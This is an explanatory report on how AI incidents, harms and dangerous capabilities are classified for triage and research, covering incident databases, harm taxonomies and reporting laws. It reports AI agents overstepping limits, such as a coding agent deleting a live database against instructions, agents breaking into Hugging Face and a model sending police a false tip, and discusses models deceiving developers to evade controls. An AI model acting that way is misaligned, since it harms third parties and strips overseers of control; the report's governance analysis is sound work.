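# Classifying AI incidents, harms and dangerous capabilities for triage and for research

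## What is being classified, and what do triage and research each need?

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm, such as when a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself or a driving system brakes on an empty motorway and causes a crash. Companies, regulators and volunteers record these events and sort them by cause, type of harm, severity and other features. Developers and government institutes also sort AI models by what they can do, because a model that could help someone build a weapon calls for precautions before anyone tries to use it that way.

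People classify AI incidents, harms and dangerous capabilities for two purposes, triage and research. Triage means sorting new cases by the response they need, under time pressure and with incomplete evidence, as when an engineer decides at midnight whether to wake a director. Researchers sort cases to compare them across systems, sources and years, for instance to learn whether chatbots do more damage per user than they did last year. Both groups use the same reports and most of the same vocabulary, so they can easily use a label made for one purpose for the other.

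### Events, outcomes and dispositions

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI assistant that suggests drug doses recommends ten times the right dose of a blood thinner, a nurse gives it, and the patient bleeds. The event is an incident, and the bleeding is the harm. If a pharmacist notices the error and stops the dose, the event is a near miss, meaning it could have led to harm but did not. If a technician discovers that the assistant misreads any weight entered in pounds, and no patient's weight has been entered that way yet, the flaw is a hazard, meaning an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

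A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. The dosing assistant probably has none. A general-purpose model from the same supplier might have one. In a sealed test, it breaks into a copy of the hospital's network without human help, though nobody has asked it to do so anywhere else.

Incidents, harms and capabilities are different kinds of thing. An incident is an event, with a time and a place. A harm is an outcome, and one incident can produce several. A capability is something a model can do, even if it has never done it. Testers have to elicit it by setting the model tasks, giving it tools and varying the instructions. Success shows that the model has the capability, but failure may only mean that the testers asked badly, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

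Industry practice also separates capabilities from events. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), frontier safety policies, which developers of the most advanced models set for themselves, pair pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities with tiers of safety measures planned in advance. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among leading developers that treats "capabilities of concern" as a separate category from vulnerabilities and from threats such as unauthorised access to a model.

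The border between incident and near miss is less settled. Other bodies most often borrow the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Near misses are therefore classed as hazards. The definition is otherwise broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, deliberate misuse counts as use, and a developer can cause an incident before release by training a model on material it had no right to use.

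The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built from press and other third-party reports, uses a broader definition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that its editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so they list Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident. The pharmacist's catch would therefore be an incident in this database but a hazard in the other collection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds the same split across the field, with policy bodies mostly requiring realised harm and several public databases also including events that might have caused it. A count of "AI incidents" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

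Even when an event clearly caused harm, it can be hard to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm to the families ended, and an editor could reasonably record one incident or one for every family.

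### Taxonomies, dimensions and severity scales

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them. Most taxonomies of incidents have several dimensions. Each is an independent question about the case, meaning its answer can change while the others stay the same. For the hospital overdose, a coder (the person or language model that assigns the categories) might record the cause as a system malfunction, the type of harm as physical, and the severity as level 3 of 5, because the patient needed treatment and recovered. If an intruder had altered the dose on purpose, the cause would be different but the injury would still be coded the same way.

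The third question is answered with a severity scale, an ordered set of levels for how bad an outcome was or could have been. The distance between levels is not fixed, so two incidents at level 2 do not add up to one at level 4, and an average severity of 2.7 has no obvious meaning. It must also be clear whether a scale ranks the actual outcome or the possible one. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined a case in which a platform for AI agents had left a database exposed. They rated the actual harm at level 2 to 3 and the potential harm, had someone exploited the flaw, at 4 to 5. Either rating is defensible, but a table should not mix the two kinds.

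Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions of harm, drawn from more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments, including type, severity, geographic scale, reversibility and materialisation (whether the harm actually happened). These dimensions can easily overlap. For example, one of the list's severity scales runs from hazard through incident, serious incident and accident to catastrophe. A coder who uses it records severity and materialisation together, and has to rank a near miss that could have killed fifty people below an incident that bruised one person. Perset and Aranda present the list as a baseline for discussion and leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

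### Two jobs for one label

| | Triage | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who acts on this case, and how soon | Whether a kind of harm is growing, and why |
| Time | Hours or days | Months or years |
| Evidence | Whatever has arrived so far | Accumulated reports and investigations, often patchy |
| Who codes | Staff on duty, response teams, officials | Database editors, academics, language models |
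| Worst error | A serious case that nobody passes on | A bias that changes between sources or years |
| Label must last | Until better evidence arrives | As long as anyone compares the cases |

Triage ends with an instruction about what to do with a case. Gomez and colleagues' framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response has only three results: escalate, alert or discard. Escalating a case means passing it to people with more authority, expertise or resources. Some events are escalated immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, such as when a model helps with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or a developer loses control of its model. The reasoning is that the time to intervene is short, the likely damage is severe and irreversible, and the developer can see the model's behaviour but not its later effects in the world. Triage categories therefore have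 to rest on things that somebody can observe early, which makes "caused serious injury" a poor trigger for a company that will only learn of the injury from the news.

The law also sets short deadlines for the most serious cases, from 24 hours to about two weeks, and the time available to respond may get shorter. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than human responders can react.

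Speed reduces accuracy. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Anthropic wanted to disclose incidents quickly and had an AI agent search 141,000 test transcripts for them. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. False alarms also add work, since staff must check each alert, and Sidhu and colleagues expect sensitivity and workload to become harder to balance as systems grow. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that anomalies and near misses often belong in voluntary channels and should not all trigger formal reports. Its members have an interest in this question because they would have to file those reports, but the volume is a real problem.

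Raw incident counts are also hard for researchers to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that these counts combine how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. Exposure is the amount of use or contact in which a harm could have occurred. Suppose the invented hospital records four overdoses in one year and eight in the next, while the assistant's suggestions rise from 100,000 to 300,000. The count doubles, but the recorded rate falls from 4 to about 2.7 per 100,000 suggestions. If staff reported only half of the overdoses in the first year and all of them in the second, the true rate fell from 8 to about 2.7.

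Incident counts can also mislead, depending on the unit counted. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. But their estimate of the number of conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the 2025 entries described whole populations of users.

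Research can tolerate errors that triage cannot. Databases built from news over-represent dramatic events reported in English. If that skew stays the same from year to year, comparisons between years may still be sound, which is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers. Consistency doesn't help a response team that overlooks the same kind of emergency every year. Researchers can also leave a case unclassified, and Mengesha and colleagues treat "unclassifiable" as a proper finding. In triage, leaving a case unlabelled usually amounts to deciding not to act.

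Triage and research favor opposite approaches to grouping reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools records from three public databases and has a language model judge which of them describe the same incident. It tells the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge erases an incident, while a missed one leaves a duplicate. Gomez and colleagues lean toward grouping, because many small cases may deserve escalation together when none would alone, though they ask a slightly different question, whether separate incidents share a root cause.

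More time does not always bring better evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes, from the same NIST workshop, that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. A researcher who studies it a year later therefore depends on what the people doing triage saved. Labelling incidents is also slow. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had labels from one of its two main taxonomies and 188 from the other. Labels can also become outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a taxonomy of technical methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

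At eleven o'clock on the night of the overdose, the safety officer at the invented hospital knew that one patient was bleeding and that two other wards had reported odd figures. She labeled the case red, which here means that staff switch off the assistant in every ward and call the supplier. By morning it turned out that a faulty printer had caused the other wards' odd figures. Red was still the right label given what she knew, but it is nearly useless for comparing incidents across hospitals. She chose it partly because this hospital has no pharmacist at night to check doses by hand, and a larger hospital might have labeled the same event amber. A count of red labels across hospitals would therefore reflect staffing as well as danger.

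Eight months later a researcher codes the case as a malfunction, physical harm, level 3, and can compare it with cases from anywhere else that uses the same rules. Those codes would not have helped the safety officer, because they leave out whether the assistant was still running and how many patients were due a dose, and because level 3 depends on a recovery that had not happened yet.

Gomez and colleagues tried their framework on ten incidents and discarded three: an alleged ricin plot, a case of military AI targeting, and a failure to pass on a credible warning. "Discard" means that an incident needs no international response or, for military cases, that it is outside the framework's scope. A researcher who took the label to mean "minor" would badly misjudge all three.

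### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

From July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed a series of cases in which their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, many of them during tests. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (Associated Press, 2026) follows these disclosures into late October. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing cases by the type and severity of their impact on outsiders, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Governments had begun to write one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a White House task force ordered a process for reporting incidents to federal officials, and how three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October. The guidance defines "control incident" without requiring harm to anyone outside the developer.

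Counts of incidents varied widely. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga said the four developers had disclosed roughly 30 accounts of incidents between July and October, and put his own tally at more than 80. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* cites Axios, whose unnamed sources reported tens of thousands of incidents in recent months, most not known to have caused real-world harm. That figure covers any action that independent evaluators would consider problematic, in internal tests as well as in ordinary use. Under the OECD definition, the cases without harm would be hazards at most.

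## How do the taxonomies used to study AI incidents work?

Researchers classify AI incidents to find out what harm followed, why the event happened or how the system failed. Most taxonomies cover one of these questions well and the others briefly or not at all. They also differ in who assigns the labels, from pairs of trained coders to language models. Several draw on the same reports in the AI Incident Database, so one event can have three or four sets of labels that hardly overlap.

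### What harm followed

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote unusually strict rules for deciding whether an AI system caused a harm. CSET published its general framework in *Adding structure to AI Harm*, and its staff adapted that framework into the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for the AI Incident Database. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four required elements: an entity that experienced harm, a "harm event or harm issue", a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of a technology, and a technology that is an AI system. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that a harm event is harm that happened and a harm issue is harm that reasonably could happen. In the invented hospital, the patient is the entity, the bleeding is the harm event, and the recommended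 dose links it to the assistant. If the assistant turned out to be a plain lookup table, the same injury would not count as AI harm.

The coder determines the level of AI tangible harm in steps, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists field by field. The first eight questions are about the setting, such as whether the system could move physical objects, whether it served entertainment, and whether it was in use or on test. From the answers, the coder judges whether anyone should have expected harm in that setting. The next field records whether tangible harm occurred, and the coder must ignore whether AI was involved when filling it in. Separate fields then cover the AI system, the causal link and the victim, each with the answers yes, no or maybe. The coder combines these into a level of AI tangible harm only at the end. This order is sensible because a coder who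 already blames the AI may be quicker to see an injury.

Tangible harm means injury, damage or loss that somebody could observe, and coders note whether it happened, was imminent or was more remote. For intangible harm, CSET chose a few "special interest" subjects: unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, detrimental content, violations of rights or democratic norms, lost access to public services, and effects on minors. Tangible harm requires a specific victim who is identifiable in principle, while intangible harm requires only a describable group, such as the users of Twitter. Coders need evidence of discrimination and may not infer it from what they would expect of such a system.

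Other fields record the sector, the location, and the numbers of people killed and injured. Another field records one of three levels of autonomy. At level 1 the system acts with nobody watching, at level 2 a person watches and can override it, and at level 3 a person decides whether to follow its suggestion. The dosing assistant is at level 3. The count of injured people doesn't reflect severity, so a lost limb and a scraped elbow each add one.

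Two CSET coders classified every incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and a random sample went through a further check. The definition excludes many incidents. Of those CSET labelled, 15 concerned health and social work, and only 7 of these met all four elements. In information and communication, 59 of 82 did. A researcher who counts "AI harm in health care" without applying the definition therefore gets a number about twice as large.

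CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The reports often limited what even careful coders could determine. Of the roughly 100 incidents in CSET's first edition, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 41 in which harm occurred, 15 near misses and 44 in which the coders could not tell.

The MIT AI Risk Repository starts from risks that people could foresee rather than from incidents. It gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The version in the AI Incident Database divides these into 23 subdomains. Some of the categories fit events badly. For example, "competitive dynamics" is a condition of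 an industry, and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" describes a model.

Mylius (2025) points out in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the domain taxonomy also has no category for physical injury, financial loss or damage to property. Of the 988 incidents labelled on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, 253 are in the largest subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness", which could include both a fatal crash and a garbled restaurant menu. For many incidents, the label describes the kind of AI problem more than what happened to people, although Sidhu and colleagues group this taxonomy with those that sort by harm.

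Mylius's remedy was a scale of harm severity. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a website that reclassifies the database's incidents, now uses a longer version of that scale. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten types come from CSET's work: bodily injury, financial loss, property loss, damage to infrastructure, damage to the environment, abusive content, unequal treatment, and breaches of rights, privacy and democratic norms. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

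MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents. In the version that Mylius described in 2025, the model read all the reports on an incident, summarised them, listed the harms and assigned the MIT risk categories. In a second request, the model rated each harm using only the structured list, because commentary in news stories had caused errors. The model also wrote a short reason for each decision and rated its own confidence. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot comparison of eight models with two expert reviewers. MIT calls the trends in the data indicative.

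Mylius does not claim that level 4 for privacy equals level 4 for physical harm, so the scale does not support adding or ranking levels across types of harm. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so a minor bruise may get the same rating as a case in which nobody was in physical danger. The data therefore cannot show how often small injuries occur.

The OECD runs a much larger collection with far less human labour. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Each group that concerns an AI incident or hazard becomes one record. In mid-November 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 records. A record can include the type of harm, the people affected, the industry, the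 business function, the system's task, its level of autonomy and the OECD AI principles involved. These fields are filled in unevenly, and many records don't give a level of autonomy.

Every record also includes an AI-generated explanation of why it counts as an incident or a hazard, and these explanations show how broad the categories are. The Monitor labelled it an "incident" when Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, although he got them back. It labelled Norway's limits on new data centres a hazard because the centres might cause power shortages, and it gave the same label to Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. Both hazards fit the words "could plausibly lead to harm", but few safety engineers would group them with a flaw in a dosing assistant. Anyone using the Monitor to study near misses would have to read the hazards one at a time.

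People choose and code the cases in AIAAIC, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository. Golpayegani and colleagues report that it holds more than 2,200 incidents from the media, labelled by sector, technology, purpose and effects on individuals, society, the environment and the provider. A later extension divides harm into 9 categories and 69 sub-categories, a finer division than CSET or MIT offers. The repository also includes controversies, where people object to a system that may not have injured anyone, so it is much better for studying public complaints about AI than for counting injuries.

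### Why it happened

The MIT repository has a second taxonomy, for causes, with three fields. *Entity* records whether the main cause was an AI system, a human or something else. *Intent* records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. *Timing* records whether it arose before or after deployment. Each field has an "Other" option for unclear cases. The hospital overdose would be classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

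These fields are quick to fill in and easy to compare, but they explain little. The entity field records which party a source *presents* as the main cause. Suppose a recruitment program rejects women because its developers trained it on the records of a mostly male workforce. A coder may choose AI, since the program made the decisions, or human, since people chose the data. For incidents taken from the press, the choice probably depends on how the journalist told the story. The model that labelled the 988 incidents assigned 699 to AI and 281 to human.

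The timing field hardly separates the cases, because 958 of the 988 occurred after deployment. It may become more useful now that developers are disclosing what their agents did during tests.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a taxonomy for the technical causes of incidents. It has three linked lists, which cover what the system was for (such as face recognition), how its makers built it (such as with a transformer) and which technical fault led to the harm (such as too little training data). Outsiders seldom know these causes for certain, so coders mark each label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. They also attach the passage of the report that supports the label, and can explain their reasoning in a comment. Coders can add labels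 to the lists when new technologies arrive.

The coder starts with the system's goal, the easiest question, because nearly every news report makes it clear. She then infers the likely method from specialist knowledge and the methods recorded for earlier incidents with the same goal. Finally, she uses the goal, the method and the earlier cases to infer the likely fault. Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate this on a case in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The goal is translation. Two earlier translation failures, one of them a gender bias in Google Translate, help the coder identify a neural network as the likely method, and limited training data and a skewed data distribution as the likely faults.

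In the first trial of GMF, coders with doctoral-level training labelled 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 causes of failure, and marked slightly more than half of all labels "potential". Marking uncertain labels this way is GMF's best feature, because a researcher can drop them and see whether a finding still holds. Its reliance on earlier cases is a weakness, because if coders infer faults partly from what previous coders wrote about similar systems, a pattern such as "translation systems fail because of skewed data" may reinforce itself. The attached passages give some protection, since anyone can check whether the incident report supports the label.

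In GMF, disagreement between coders also counts as information. Pittaras and McGregor expect coders to differ most over systems whose workings are opaque. This is plausible, but coders may also differ because a label is vaguely defined.

### How an agent failed

An AI agent can take actions through other software, such as editing files or sending messages, so its failures depend on its permissions as well as on the model. None of the older taxonomies requires the person classifying an incident to record those permissions. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) set out to fill this gap with *The Agent Incident Registry*, which contains 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. Each record has a source, a supporting word-for-word quotation and a permanent number.

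The registry keeps apart several facts that the word "incident" tends to merge:

- Causal role: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on the AI's output, or someone merely drew a response out of it.
- Route to disclosure: an attack or attempt in the wild, a safety failure with no attacker, a flaw that someone reported responsibly, or a research demonstration.
- Realised harm: true only if a real party suffered a real consequence.
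- Autonomy: assistant, copilot that needs approval, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, judged by what the system did in the event and not by its marketing.

Further fields cover the part of the system involved (12 values), how the failure began (8 families) and the safeguards in place. Kumar and colleagues compare two cases from 2025. A coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything, which counts as realised harm by a semi-autonomous system. Researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot could leak data, but nobody documented a customer whose data had leaked, so the harm counts as unrealised.

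The separation matters when interpreting the statistics. Harm was realised in 184 of the 487 records (38%), but that share mostly reflects how many researchers published their findings, not the risk of using agents. Of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and safety failures, 179 involved realised harm, compared with 5 of the 285 responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. The same problem affects comparisons by autonomy. Among generative systems where the agent acted, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, but the fully autonomous group also contains far more events from the wild.

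Even required fields can lack information. In 390 of the 487 cases, the sources gave no information about whether safeguards worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. Kumar and colleagues make these gaps visible by requiring coders to enter "unknown" rather than leave a blank that could be mistaken for "no". One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them all, so the registry has no measure of independent agreement. The registry's creators work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

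| Taxonomy | Main question | What coders record | Who codes | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | What harm followed | Tangible and intangible harm, causal link, victim, sector, autonomy | Two people per incident | Nearly 300 incidents; ended in 2024 |
| MIT domain taxonomy | What harm followed, by type of risk | 7 domains, 23 subdomains | Language model | 988 incidents inside the AI Incident Database |
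| MIT tracker's harm scale | What harm followed, and how bad | 13 types of harm, 5 levels each | Language model | Every incident in the database, according to MIT |
| OECD Monitor | What harm followed, and to whom | Incident or hazard, harm type, people affected, industry, task | Automated system | About 18,935 incidents and hazards |
| AIAAIC | What harm followed | Sector, technology, purpose, effects | Human curators | More than 2,200 incidents |
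| MIT causal taxonomy | Why it happened | Entity, intent, timing | Language model | 988 incidents inside the database |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Why it happened, technically | Goals, methods, causes; each known or potential | Technical experts | 41 incidents at first, about 200 by 2024 |
| Agent Incident Registry | How an agent failed | Causal role, disclosure, autonomy, path, safeguards, outcome | One curator and one reviewer | All 487 of its own records |

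### Why one database hosts several taxonomies

The AI Incident Database has no single official taxonomy. Its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, Sidhu and colleagues explain, so they let outside groups contribute their own taxonomies. The database's *List of taxonomies* shows three: CSET, GMF and MIT. Each must meet a standard of quality and completeness, but its contributors remain responsible for it.

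Sidhu and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that competing taxonomies can coexist, while competing definitions of an incident cause friction. A definition can decide who must report what, and a company cannot obey two that conflict. The overdose, however, can be classified as tangible harm under CSET, a lack of robustness under MIT and a potential flaw in data capture under GMF without contradiction.

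The drawback is that few incidents have every kind of label. Someone who wants to know which technical faults cause the worst injuries needs cases that both CSET and GMF coders have labelled. Based on Paeth and colleagues' 2024 count, there were at most 188 such cases.

In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues wrote that none of the hosted taxonomies covered the full AI Incident Database, which was correct for the labels inside the database. The MIT labels covered the most incidents, with 988 in a copy of the page from that month. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), so the MIT labels covered a little over 60% of the database. By mid-November the newest case on the database's home page was number 1828, and CSET's labels covered nearly 300 incidents, about a sixth of that number.

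The statement looks out of date once the tracker is included. MIT says its harm scale rates each incident in the database, and Mylius reported in April 2025 that his tool had already processed the whole collection. The 988 labels may be left over from an early run that nobody has refreshed. By MIT's account, full coverage exists, but on a separate website and only because a language model does the classifying. Human coders had little chance of keeping up, since CSET's teams coded about 12 incidents a month over two years, while the database added 148 between May and July 2026, or about 49 a month.

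### What the taxonomies leave out

All of these collections rely on information that somebody made public. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which derives 13 types of incident from 202 cases of privacy and ethical harm, acknowledges that events known only inside companies and governments are missing or under-represented. Adding fields cannot fix this. The hospital's overdose would enter most of these databases only if a relative called a newspaper, and the error the pharmacist caught would almost certainly never appear. The Agent Incident Registry draws on security advisories and researchers' disclosures as well as the press, which broadens its coverage but introduces another bias. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main analysis, and the registry's collectors searched in English.

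The taxonomies also record diffuse harms poorly, meaning harms that build up across many small events. MIT states that its tracker cannot capture them because it rates one incident at a time, and gives the displacement of workers as an example. CSET's rules make them hard to record because a coder needs a direct link from one system's behaviour to the harm. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event, which, taken literally, excludes gradual harm. As a result, the five largest domains in MIT's labels account for 948 of the 988 incidents, leaving about 40 for human-computer interaction and for socioeconomic and environmental harm combined. The OECD Monitor does list such cases, including 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. But it records them when someone announces a number, so it also misses slow harms that nobody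 has measured.

Neither taxonomy covers causes outside the technology in much detail. GMF deals with technical faults by design, and its creators planned to add other perspectives later. MIT's "human" category covers everyone from a fraudster to a tired nurse. The invented hospital had no pharmacist on duty at night. That may have mattered more than any flaw in the software, but neither taxonomy has an obvious place to record it.

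The basic counts also don't reflect scale. In the AI Incident Database, incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan whose organisers allegedly used AI voice-changing software and defrauded more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 is a driverless bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody. A chart of incidents per year gives the two equal weight. MIT's severity levels can separate them, and CSET's fields for deaths and injuries would help with other cases.

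## How do the schemes used to decide on a response work?

Triage schemes require, or at least recommend, action based on an incident's label, whereas nobody has to act on the labels that CSET's coders assign. A case that meets a triage scheme's definition goes to a particular recipient, often by a deadline, but a case that misses it may not be reported to anyone, even if it almost caused a disaster. Legislators drafted most of the current laws before the summer of 2026, with deaths and catastrophes in mind. Since then, developers have mostly had to classify events in which an AI agent accesses something it should not and, as far as anyone knows, injures nobody.

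### Laws that require a report

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition depends only on the outcome, it covers an ordinary programming error that kills a patient, but not an agent that defeats every control its developer set up without causing any of these outcomes. It also excludes near misses, such as the overdose that the invented hospital's pharmacist stopped.

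The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). The Act does not specify a number of days.

Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. They must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later, which suits triage well. However,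 the July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was an early test of the reporting duty for general-purpose models. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the attack, because it arguably led to none of the four outcomes. Guidance from the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding, so a compliance officer reading the Act could reasonably have concluded that no duty applied.

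California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Its trigger is a "critical safety incident", and the law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
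- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can act on it, such as the police.

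SB 53's item on deception comes closest to covering near misses because it requires no injury, but its test is still hard to meet. A developer can often see from the transcript that a model concealed something. Deciding whether the concealment "materially" increases the chance of a catastrophe takes a much longer argument, and a company has an incentive to conclude that it doesn't.

California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. GovAI, a think tank, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. In November, a panel of experts convened by California's governor proposed cutting the 15-day window to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous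 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the panel also proposed extending the disclosure rules to loss-of-control cases such as the Hugging Face attack. The wider definition would make more difference, because a shorter deadline wouldn't affect cases that the law doesn't cover.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report to the state. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which has the same deadline and also starts at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta write that both laws use essentially California's definition, which no AI breakout so far has clearly met. New York will therefore receive reports of the same narrow set of cases as California, usually sooner.

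Such deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and, according to TechRadar, nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach of its Medicare statistics portal 84 days after it happened. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI had known about the breach for a month by then. A 24-hour rule would have removed most of that month, but not the seven or eight weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach. Hoefer makes a similar point about the Philadelphia case, where the time to detection was separate from the time to notification. Only better monitoring can shorten the time to detection.

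### When the AI system is the source

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance with ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Its central term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which federal documents now use instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

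According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised control of physical equipment.

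The same event can be a control incident for one company and an ordinary intrusion for another. The Hugging Face attack looks like a control incident from OpenAI's side, but for Hugging Face it was an ordinary intrusion, which a victim would report to CISA and the police. The laws' triggers depend mostly on what happened to people and property, while the trigger for a control incident depends on what the agent did, whether or not there was a victim outside the developer.

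"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The practices treat an action as instructed if the agent was obeying text that an attacker planted in a web page (prompt injection), or if the model has a deliberately planted backdoor. This separates systems that somebody manipulated from those that departed from their task by themselves, since the two need different repairs. "Significant" excludes trivial departures, but someone has to judge significance while the event's consequences may still be unfolding.

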